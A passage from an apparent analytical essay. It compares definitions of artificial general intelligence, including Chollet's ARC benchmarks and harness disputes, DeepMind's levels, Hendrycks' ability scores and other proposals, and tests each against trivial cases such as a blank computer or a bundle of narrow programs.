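A blank computer scores zero because it never becomes skilled at anything. If a programmer installs a chess engine, the engine counts as priors, and the programmer gets the credit for it.

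This result depends on what we count as part of the system and what we count as its training. Suppose we treat the installation as a lesson, and the computer starts with only a few instructions for storing and running whatever program it receives. Its priors are close to 0 and its experience is 1, since the lesson contained the whole solution. The generalization difficulty is close to 1, because the computer only had to accept a file during training, and the simplest program that does so is useless for playing chess. The contribution is therefore about 1, more than twice the quick learner's. To exclude the blank computer, we have to count an installation as a change to the system, or limit lessons to the kind that a person could learn from. Chollet recommends a similar limit for tests, which he says should require only a human-sized amount of practice or training data.

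The other cases are easier to exclude. A lookup table filled in beforehand scores zero for the same reason as the hard-coded solver. A table that fills itself in during training can earn a little credit where new situations resemble old ones, as the nearest-example program did with the point at −0.1. An agent that acts at random rarely reaches the required skill, and one that always does the same thing either fails or had the solution from the start. In a bundle of narrow programs, each program scores zero on its own task and none can learn a task outside the bundle, so adding more programs would not raise the score. Chollet's definition does best on this case, which most of the other definitions have trouble excluding.

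People qualify easily, since they learn constantly and the scope consists of tasks they can learn. A system that has finished learning is a less clear case. Chollet regards a trained program that no longer changes as a product of intelligence, with skill but no intelligence of its own. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026), which divides what a system learns by the energy it uses to learn it, avoids this conclusion by also counting what the system has already learned. A system that has stopped learning then has zero efficiency at learning but not zero intelligence. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, one speaker doubts that everything people mean by intelligence comes down to efficiency in acquiring skills, but grants that such efficiency is a sign of it.

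### Whether brute force is excluded

A program search that tries the shortest programs first would stop at "true if above zero" and then fail on the next point. Chollet says such a system can do well only on tasks with no generalization difficulty, which add nothing to its score. His definition therefore seems to exclude exhaustive program search.

But the definition excludes the search because the search chooses badly among programs, not because it is slow. A search could continue past the first program that fits and choose by a better rule than length. The formula has no term for computation, so taking 40 billion years would not lower that search's score. Chollet listed computation, time, energy and risk as other factors that one could add, but left them out because he thought efficiency with information was the most useful thing for researchers to work on. *A Matter of Time* (2026) includes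 several such factors. It divides the gain in competence by a combined measure of data, energy, development and time, and counts the gain only to the extent that the system also keeps itself going, as living things must.

The omission soon mattered in practice, because Chollet's own puzzles turned out to be vulnerable to brute force.

### Program search and the first ARC puzzles

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles with colored grids. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of grids, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be to complete a symmetrical pattern, or to extend a line until it bounces off an obstacle. The test-taker then gets a new grid and has three attempts to draw the result exactly.

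To fit the definition, the puzzles use only ideas that psychologists think people are born with or acquire very early, such as objects, small numbers and simple geometry, so that people and machines can start with similar priors. Each puzzle gives only a few examples, which limits experience. Chollet kept 200 of the 1,000 puzzles private so that developers could not solve them in advance and write the answers into their programs. Three people with high IQs worked on the puzzles separately, and at least one of them solved each puzzle.

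In 2020, 913 teams entered the first public contest, on Kaggle. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the winning program solved about 20 percent of the private puzzles by brute-force search. Its developer had written a library of operations on grids, and the program tried combinations of them until some fit the examples. A library of 100 operations gives 100 million sequences of four, which a computer can work through fairly quickly. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) reports that basic brute-force search could technically have reached 49 percent as early as 2020.

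*Hey Pentti, We Did (More of) It!* (2025) quotes an interview in which Chollet said that even extremely crude brute force could solve ARC at human level, given the right language for writing the programs. He added that OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had no fixed score on the test without a set limit, and that the same had been true of brute-force search.

The definition partly guards against this, because the library counts as priors, which lower the score. It contains much of the relevant knowledge, and whoever wrote it had studied the published puzzles to see which operations were useful. But Chollet had recommended this approach in 2019, when he suggested developing a language that could express the solution to any ARC puzzle. He believed that doing so was critical to progress on general AI. If someone wrote a library that covered most of what people can learn, a crude search through it might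 score fairly well on his formula, and the only remaining objection would be the amount of computation it used.

### Harder puzzles and published costs

Language models made little progress on ARC at first. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), developers scaled them up more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, while the best scores on the test stayed around 34 percent. In 2024, entrants who trained their models further on each puzzle's examples reached 53.5 percent. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3, which work through a problem at length before answering, then did much better than earlier language models.

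ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025. According to *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), its designers wanted to make brute-force search less effective, run their own tests of the puzzles on people, and spread scores over a wider useful range. The new puzzles combine several rules or require the test-taker to work out what a symbol means. They take people about five minutes on average, compared with 30 seconds for the old ones. More than 400 people without special training tested the puzzles. ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet set up with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop to run the tests, reported that the winner of that year's contest solved 24 percent of the private puzzles at a cost of 20 cents each.

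ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* now plots each system's score against its cost per task, on the grounds that intelligence means solving problems efficiently. This makes computation part of the test again, although the formula still omits it. Cost is an imperfect substitute for computation because the same program becomes cheaper to run as hardware improves, but it does show when a system has reached its score through an enormous search.

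Developers could still raise a model's score by adding training data. A model can generate millions of puzzles similar to the public ones, solve them, check the solutions and train on the correct ones. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that this has happened with both sets of puzzles, whether or not anyone intended it. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3, it gave the model grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or colors. The model still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which are the colors ARC uses for those numbers.

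### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player must discover both by experimenting. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

The designers tried to keep out trivial cases. They had a program press keys at random for up to a million steps and required that it never complete a level beyond the first. They also considered two games too similar if one program could play both and was less than half as long as two separate programs joined together.

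The score depends on how many moves a player needs compared with people who are new to the game. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the ratio is squared, so a system that takes 100 moves on a level where a person takes 10 gets 1 percent. Taking fewer moves than the person earns no bonus. This heavily penalizes trial and error within the game, but only moves count, so a system can calculate between them for any length of time without lowering its score. The robot that tests every code in its memory before touching the lock would also score well, though its costs would appear on the leaderboard.

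People could solve all the games. The April revision of *ARC-AGI-3* gives the best AI score at launch as 0.50 percent, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Press reports in March had given it as 0.37 percent, for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

One early experiment shows why Chollet insists that tasks be new to the developers. Researchers hand-built a harness, the software around a model, for one game. The Decoder reported that Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on that game with the harness, but 0 on a game the harness was not designed for. The skill on the first game came largely from the people who built the harness.

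### Two harnesses and two scores

In July 2026, OpenAI complained that the official harness put its models at a disadvantage. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. When the record grew too long, the harness also deleted the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old material instead of deleting it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48 percent.

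Chollet accepted much of the complaint. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He considered general settings that any customer could use fair, as long as testers reported them and the cost.

ARC Prize then began to report two scores. Its Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. Its Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that the model's own developer designed. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave results for both at several levels of reasoning effort:

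| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |

Astra scored 34 points higher with OpenAI's memory features and no reasoning effort than it did without them at maximum effort, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The article also corrects a widespread comparison, which had appeared in TNW's own coverage, between Astra's 99.9 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent. Sol's score came from the standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7 percent.

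The two scores belong to different systems, Astra with a notebook and Astra with a much better memory. The standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models. The higher score seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, because a person remembers what she was thinking between moves, and the memory features contain no knowledge of the games. But ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, which Astra did not fully do.

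Harnesses that provide more than memory are harder to judge. In another experiment, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code, and the model built its own maze solver and a program to predict where guards would move. People in the original tests had no such tools. The software project Strands Agents has since claimed a score of 99.95 percent for Claude Opus 5 with its own harness, compared with an official score of 30.16 percent. The claim deserves caution until someone else confirms it, because it is a vendor's figure for its own product.

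### What a solved test shows about the definition

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer moves than the median successful person on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected move efficiency to keep separating people from machines, and acknowledges that Astra has passed human level on this measure. It still says "we are not claiming that it is AGI".

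ARC Prize had said at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, while much of what people learn to do has neither. A system could learn such games quickly but still be slow to learn how to run a meeting. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises this as a problem for Chollet's approach in general, because a test built around one class of abstract puzzle may measure only aptitude for those puzzles. This is a strong objection to the tests but not to the definition, which covers everything people can learn.

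The tests also leave part of the formula unmeasured, because counting moves shows how much experience Astra needed within a game but not how much relevant knowledge it brought from its training. Chollet advises comparing only systems with similar priors, which is almost impossible with a model trained on a large share of what people have written. If that training included millions of invented puzzle games, Astra's priors for ARC-AGI-3 would be high and its efficiency, in Chollet's sense, much lower than the move counts suggest. There is no evidence that it did, though people outside OpenAI can't easily rule it out.

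Adding other costs would also change the comparison. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. The bill for Astra's 99.9 percent comes to about $139 a game if we divide it by all 135 games, but the test used only some of them, so the actual figure is higher.

In 2019, Chollet suggested that a program that solved ARC at human level could learn a wide range of tasks from a few demonstrations. He called this highly speculative and compared it with Newell's hope in the 1970s that progress in computer chess would lead to broader abilities. The comparison may be too pessimistic, since the reasoning models that did well on ARC were also useful for programming. But his definition gives a reason to distrust any single test, even a good one. It is based on how well a system handles tasks that are new to both the system and its developers, and once a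 test is famous, developers know what kind of task to expect.

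## Definitions by comparison with human abilities

A human-referenced definition uses what people can do to set the range and level of ability a machine needs. It excludes a blank computer, which can't hold a conversation, check a bill or plan a trip as people can. Agents that act at random or always do the same thing fail for the same reason. Exhaustive program search also fails if the comparison includes speed, because it could take 40 billion years to answer a question.

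This remedy is ambiguous, because "what people can do" might refer to an average adult, to experts in their own fields, or to humanity as a whole. An individual person may qualify on one reading and fail on another. Human abilities are also a poor standard for judging minds whose abilities are very different from ours. And most definitions of this kind depend only on results, so a bundle of narrow programs could pass if it covered the right tasks.

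### Google DeepMind's levels of AGI

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Shane Legg, published *Levels of AGI*, which rates a system's performance separately from its generality. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarizes the levels, and *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) repeats many of the original examples:

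| Level | Required performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Similar to an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None in 2023 |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Image generators | None in 2023 |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None in 2023 |
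| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None in 2023 |

Level 0 is for systems without AI. The narrow example is calculator software, and the general one is Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. A laptop with a programmer beside it would fit well in the same category as Mechanical Turk, because its general ability also comes from a person.

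To reach level 2 as a general system, a machine must match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. "Skilled" refers to the task in question, so a machine's translations are compared with those of people who can translate. Hardly any individual meets this standard. A good accountant may do better than most accountants, but she probably can't translate Portuguese, write software or read an X-ray. Taken literally, the table would rate her at level 1, the same level as the chatbots of 2023.

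Morris and colleagues judge systems by what they can do, not how they do it, so they can't exclude a bundle of narrow programs just because its parts are separate. But *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Morris and colleagues also expect a general system to perform metacognitive tasks, such as learning new skills. The bundle fails this requirement, which would exclude it just as well in a definition that didn't mention people.

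In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object that the table has five grades of performance above level 0 but treats generality as all or nothing. They propose several levels of generality, based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered. This describes systems of intermediate generality more realistically, but it would also let the bundle move up a level whenever someone added enough programs.

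### Ten abilities from human intelligence tests

Google's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) builds on the levels by proposing a list of human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues had already drawn up such a list and scored two models in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of a well-educated adult.

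Hendrycks and colleagues take their list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by giving many people many different tests and checking which scores rise and fall together. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes a version of the theory with a single general factor at the top, sixteen broad abilities below it and more than 80 narrow ones at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical and sensory abilities such as smell and touch, arrange the rest into ten groups worth 10 points each, and define AGI as a score of 100.

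| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories because they could not keep what they learned from one conversation to the next the way a person does. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores for only these two models, although companies had since released much stronger ones.

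A blank computer would score zero under this definition, but people would also find the standard difficult to meet. It is based on abilities that well-educated people often have, and it explicitly does not require everything that such people know between them. But the sample questions cover the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the use of contrapposto in Greek sculpture, and many professors could not answer all three. If 90 percent of educated adults met the standard for each of the ten abilities, and the abilities were independent, only 35 percent would meet all ten. The abilities are correlated, so the share would be higher, but requiring a full score would still exclude many people who are undoubtedly generally intelligent. For example, a deaf physicist would lose most of the points for auditory processing.

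If the pass mark is set below 100, the result depends on how strengths make up for weaknesses. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to a simple average. The geometric mean is an alternative that multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so GPT-5's zero for memory storage would reduce its score to zero. The proposed measure combines many kinds of average, some of which lower the score more for weaknesses than others do. GPT-5 scores about 24 percent on this measure, according to *Coherence based measure of AGI*, a forum post on the proposal.

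Neither method is obviously right. Someone with severe amnesia can't store new memories, but she may still reason well about anything in front of her, so a score of zero would be absurd. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that psychology fixes the list of abilities but not how to weight them, how to combine them, or how to adapt human tests for machines. The definition also doesn't specify whether it is enough for a system to succeed when prompted.

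### Three tiers of evidence

In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* that current language models already have general intelligence. They informally define a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They look for increasingly strong evidence of this, as we do when we judge other people, rather than setting a pass mark.

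Chen and his coauthors use three tiers, according to Erika Johnson of UC San Diego. The first covers basic literacy and adequate conversation, roughly what a Turing test requires. The second includes gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. The third requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people make. Chen and his coauthors think that leading models have reached the first two tiers. They add that general intelligence doesn't require perfection, mastery of every task or a humanlike brain.

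Their tiered approach classifies people more sensibly than a score out of 100 does. An ordinary adult meets the first tier, and so counts as intelligent without having to win an olympiad medal. A pocket calculator fails because it does only one kind of task.

In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Tim Maudlin objected that the opening definition fails because a large enough lookup table could do any task that involves typing. Block had made a similar objection to the Turing test. The tiers can still serve as a guide to actual machines, as the Turing test can, because no such table could exist.

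Maudlin also denied that it is biased to ask more of machines than of people. A shopper can recognize an apple at a glance, unless she knows that the shop also sells convincing wax fruit. Similarly, when a person answers well, we know that she has a brain like ours and is not reading from a phone. We know nothing comparable about a language model, so the same answer is weaker evidence. This seems right, and it is a reason to test machines on more varied and less predictable tasks than we would set a person, though not to ignore the results.

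Daniel Story found an inconsistency in Chen and his coauthors' argument. They define general intelligence by what humans can do, but accuse critics of favoring humans for saying that a model without a body can't do some of it. They mention Stephen Hawking, whose disability did not reduce his intelligence, and an imaginary alien who communicates only by radio. Story answered that the alien might be intelligent but would not meet their definition if controlling a body counts as a cognitive task. Chen and his coauthors could reply that it doesn't count, but they would then have to explain which tasks do. Goldfeder and colleagues also think that language is not enough, and cite a test proposed by Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen.

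Another dispute is over whether a definition should consider how efficiently a system learns. Children learn words from far less text than language models need. Chen and his coauthors reply that a chess master who took ten years to learn is just as good as one who took one year. That is true of their skill at chess, but Chollet would call the faster learner more intelligent, and a definition based only on final skill can't distinguish between them.

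The essay *Turing cycles* expresses doubt that "human-level intelligence" is a single thing. It describes such intelligence as a "grab bag of abilities", so AI may have it in one sense but not in another. On this view, one can still ask which abilities a model has, but showing that it has human-level intelligence in one sense doesn't show that it has it in the others.

### A bundle of programs that passes human tests

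If human intelligence is a collection of abilities, it is less clear what is wrong with a bundle of narrow programs. Suppose a company builds a system of ten programs, one for each group of abilities on Hendrycks and colleagues' list, and each program does as well as an educated adult on the usual tests of its ability. The system scores 100 points, but no program responds when someone asks for a seating plan for a wedding at which two of the families are not speaking to each other.

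Legg and Hutter had described this problem in *Universal Intelligence* when they criticized psychometric AI, a research program that aimed to build machines that excel at all established tests of human intelligence. They argued that these tests rely on the assumption that the test taker is not just a collection of algorithms for answering common test questions. That assumption is safe for a person but not for a computer. They cited a program by Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe that got respectable scores on IQ tests, and noted that such a machine could be nearly useless outside the test. Adding more tests would not solve the problem, because someone would still have to decide which ones to include.

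Intelligence tests work for people because human abilities are correlated. Someone who does well on a vocabulary test will usually do fairly well on puzzles with shapes too. Psychologists call what such tests have in common the general factor, or *g*. A few hours of testing can therefore predict how someone will do at many things that were not on the test. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without reference to this work. The correlations come from studies of people and may not hold for machines. They do not hold for the box, because improving its vocabulary program would have no effect on the one for shapes.

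The definition from Hendrycks and colleagues gives some protection against counting the box, a bundle of narrow programs, as AGI. It lists abilities with sample tasks, so testers can write new questions that the company has never seen. The abilities include storing new memories and working out an unstated rule from feedback. A program that could do these well in any subject would be a general learner, and the box would no longer be a bundle of narrow programs. But short special-purpose programs may be enough to pass familiar versions of these tasks, so the definition excludes the bundle only if the company can't predict the questions.

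### Not acting stupidly in a new domain

Instead of listing abilities, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong has suggested defining a generally intelligent system as one that does not act stupidly in any new domain. It doesn't have to be excellent at anything. Someone who has never sailed may be a poor sailor, for example, but she will hold on to the boat, watch what the others do and ask before she unties a rope.

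This standard handles the bundle well, because a chess engine and a translator given control of a sailing boat would either do nothing or do something absurd. It also explains a common complaint about language models. The forum essay *A bad definition of AGI* gives the example of a hairdresser who cuts a customer's hair exactly as requested and then tells him he looks awful. The haircut would earn full marks on a test of skill, but the remark is the kind of mistake that makes people doubt a machine's intelligence.

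Taken alone, though, the standard is too easy for a very cautious machine to meet, so the definition also needs a minimum level of success. A program that answered every request with "I don't know how to do that, so please ask someone else" would rarely do anything stupid. Even a blank computer would avoid most mistakes by doing nothing, although doing nothing is stupid in an emergency such as a fire.

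It could also exclude people. Drivers who meet ice for the first time often brake hard, which makes them skid, and many clever people lose money on their first investments. One might defend these mistakes as not stupid because a sensible beginner would make them too. But that defense again relies on a comparison with human beings, and it leaves open which human beings to use.

### Why no method is best at every problem

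Armstrong's phrase "any new domain" can't mean every logically possible domain, because of the no-free-lunch theorem, which Razied used against goal-completeness. David Wolpert and William Macready published the version for search methods in 1997. A related theorem shows that all methods of predicting unseen cases from examples do equally well on average across all possible problems.

A box with two buttons is enough to show how this works. Each button either turns on a light or does nothing, so there are four possible boxes. Someone presses button A and then has to predict what button B will do:

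| Button A | Button B | "B will do the same as A" | "B will do the opposite" | "B will turn on a light" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Light | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Light | Nothing | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Nothing | Light | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Nothing | Nothing | Right | Wrong | Wrong |

Each method is right about two of the four boxes, and no other method could do better. If all four boxes are equally likely, pressing A reveals nothing about B. But if the factory connects both buttons to the same wire in 80 percent of its boxes, so that they behave alike, the first method is right 80 percent of the time and the second 20 percent.

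The theorem therefore depends on giving every possible problem equal weight, which amounts to assuming that experience is no guide to anything new. No person or machine could do better than chance on average across all possible problems, so the theorem rules out a definition that requires this. A person or machine could still be good at problems in a world that has regularities.

Goldfeder and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that a system with finite energy can't be general over an infinite range of tasks, because the energy available for each task would shrink toward zero. This would follow if a system had to learn every task separately. But a child who learns to add can do any of infinitely many sums, given enough time and paper, without having learned each one separately.

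### *The Relativity of AGI*

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) builds the dependence on tasks into a formal definition. Majumdar first argues against defining AGI as the ability to solve any problem. If "any" is unrestricted, the problems include some that no computer can solve, such as deciding for every program whether it will ever stop. If the definition covers only solvable problems, Majumdar argues, the restriction supplies all of its content and the word "universal" adds nothing. The first objection is correct, but the second is too harsh, because "any task that people can learn" has substantial meaning despite being restricted.

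The paper's own definition has the form

AGI(*A* | *T*, *μ*, Π, *B*)

where *A* is the agent, *T* is a set of tasks, *μ* gives the probability of each task, Π measures performance, and *B* is a budget of time, memory and other resources. The agent has to meet nine requirements. It must succeed at most tasks, adapt quickly to new ones, benefit from earlier tasks, combine skills and withstand small disturbances. It must also pursue goals, make good use of tools, know how likely it is to succeed, and respect constraints.

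These requirements exclude the familiar trivial cases on any reasonable set of tasks. Exhaustive search exceeds the budget, and a bundle of narrow programs does not benefit from earlier tasks. People may struggle to meet the requirement to know how likely they are to succeed, because they are often overconfident. How many people qualify depends on how much error the definition allows.

Majumdar then states a series of theorems, several of which are stronger than their proofs support. The first is that an agent can count as AGI for one distribution of tasks but not for another. Majumdar proves this by picking one task that the agent does well and one that it does badly, giving all the weight to each in turn, and choosing pass marks that fit. This proof covers only performance and doesn't show that the agent also benefits from practice or from tools, as the definition requires. The theorem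 still holds if at least one agent meets all nine requirements for some distribution and fails at some other task, since giving that task all the weight would disqualify it. But the result adds little to our understanding of intelligence, because the definition already refers to the distribution.

The second theorem supposedly shows that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution of tasks can destroy an agent's generality. Suppose the definition allows failure on 5 percent of tasks and an agent fails on 2 percent. If testers add a task that the agent always fails, that task must make up a little more than 3 percent of the new distribution before the agent is disqualified. The proof uses a change larger than the permitted failure rate, so "arbitrarily small" is justified only for an agent that is already at the limit. The proof of a theorem about robustness has a similar flaw. It treats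 any harmful disturbance as a failure, which is correct only if the definition tolerates no failures.

Another theorem correctly states that an agent's worst average score, over all ways of weighting a finite list of tasks, equals its score on its worst task. For example, if an agent scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on three tasks, no weighting can bring its average below 0.7. An agent that passes every task on the list therefore passes under any weighting. This suggests that an agent can be called AGI independently of the distribution, contrary to Majumdar's conclusion.

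Majumdar also claims to limit how much an agent can transfer from one task to another. The main theorem uses a standard result to limit the expected difference between an agent's average score on its practice tasks and its average on all tasks. This is useful for judging test results, but it doesn't limit how much practice helps. An inequality in the appendix does, but it must be wrong. If new tasks are drawn independently of the practice tasks, as the definition assumes, the inequality implies that practice never improves the average score, so no agent could meet the requirement to benefit from earlier tasks.

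The last major result is that no program can correctly decide for every agent whether it is an AGI. The proof relies on Rice's theorem, which does not cover properties that depend on a time limit, and Majumdar's agents all have a limited budget. If there are finitely many tasks, each with a known probability, a tester could in principle run the agent on all of them and calculate whether it qualifies. The result might hold for some infinite sets of tasks, but the proof doesn't establish that.

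Anyone who calls a system general should specify which tasks the claim covers and within what resource limits. A definition based on human abilities can do this by specifying tasks that people do and how long people take to do them.

### Are humans general?

Some researchers think AGI should not be defined by human abilities because people are not general themselves. In *Human ≠ AGI* (2020), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy objected to treating "AGI" and "human-level AI" as synonyms. He argued that human abilities are only part of what AGI covers, so a machine could match people at everything without being an AGI. His conclusion follows if "general" means able to do whatever any possible system could do, but the no-free-lunch theorem and the unsolvable problems suggest that this meaning is hard to make precise without excluding machines too.

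Goldfeder and colleagues, who include Yann LeCun, use evolution to argue for a similar view of people. Evolution prepared people to walk but not to play chess, so they find walking easy and chess hard, while the reverse is true for computers. Goldfeder and colleagues even deny that Magnus Carlsen is good at chess, since computers play much better. But judging Carlsen against computers is also a comparison. Today's best chess program might look poor beside perfect play, but few people would call it bad at chess for that reason.

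They require a definition to set an achievable goal, to count only things that are general as general, and to allow progress to be measured. They reject Legg and Hutter's definition as unachievable, and Hendrycks and colleagues' as inconsistent on the grounds that human cognition isn't general. Their table of failed definitions includes the wording of OpenAI's charter twice, once under Morris and colleagues' name. They reject it as inconsistent in one row and as impossible to assess in the other.

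They propose superhuman adaptable intelligence in place of AGI. A system has this intelligence if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They measure it by how fast the system learns new skills. They expect such systems to consist of specialized parts, and say that the same AI should not fold both proteins and laundry.

This definition excludes all five trivial cases. A blank computer, a fixed lookup table, a constant or random agent and a bundle of narrow programs do not learn, and exhaustive search learns too slowly. The definition also excludes people, which is acceptable because it sets a goal for engineers and doesn't claim to define general intelligence. One weakness is that Goldfeder and colleagues don't say what makes a task useful. They also object that testing a machine on everything people do would require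 an ever-growing list of benchmarks, but testing it on "any task humans can do" requires the same list. Measuring speed makes each test more informative but doesn't shorten the list.

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* describes the usual ranking, with narrow AI below humans, AGI about level with them, and more advanced systems above. A system that is far better than people at some things and far worse at others has no clear place in that ranking. One response is to compare each ability with human ability separately, as the table of GPT-5's scores does, and leave out the total.

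Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, would drop the concept of AGI. In her 2024 essay *The Danger of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, she objected to reducing human intelligence to the work that markets pay for. If people accept this reduction, a machine can count as superhuman merely by producing more of that work than they do. Her objection is strong against the definition in OpenAI's charter. It is weaker against the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, who deliberately leave out economic value, though they too describe a person by performance on a list of tasks.

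If people stopped using the term "artificial general intelligence", the problem of the blank computer would mostly disappear. A delivery firm that wanted its customs forms translated by Friday would ask whether a particular machine could do it, not what a blank laptop could do in principle. But the firm might also want to know which machine could handle next year's work, which nobody can describe yet. To answer that, it would still need a way to distinguish a collection of narrow programs from a system that can learn.
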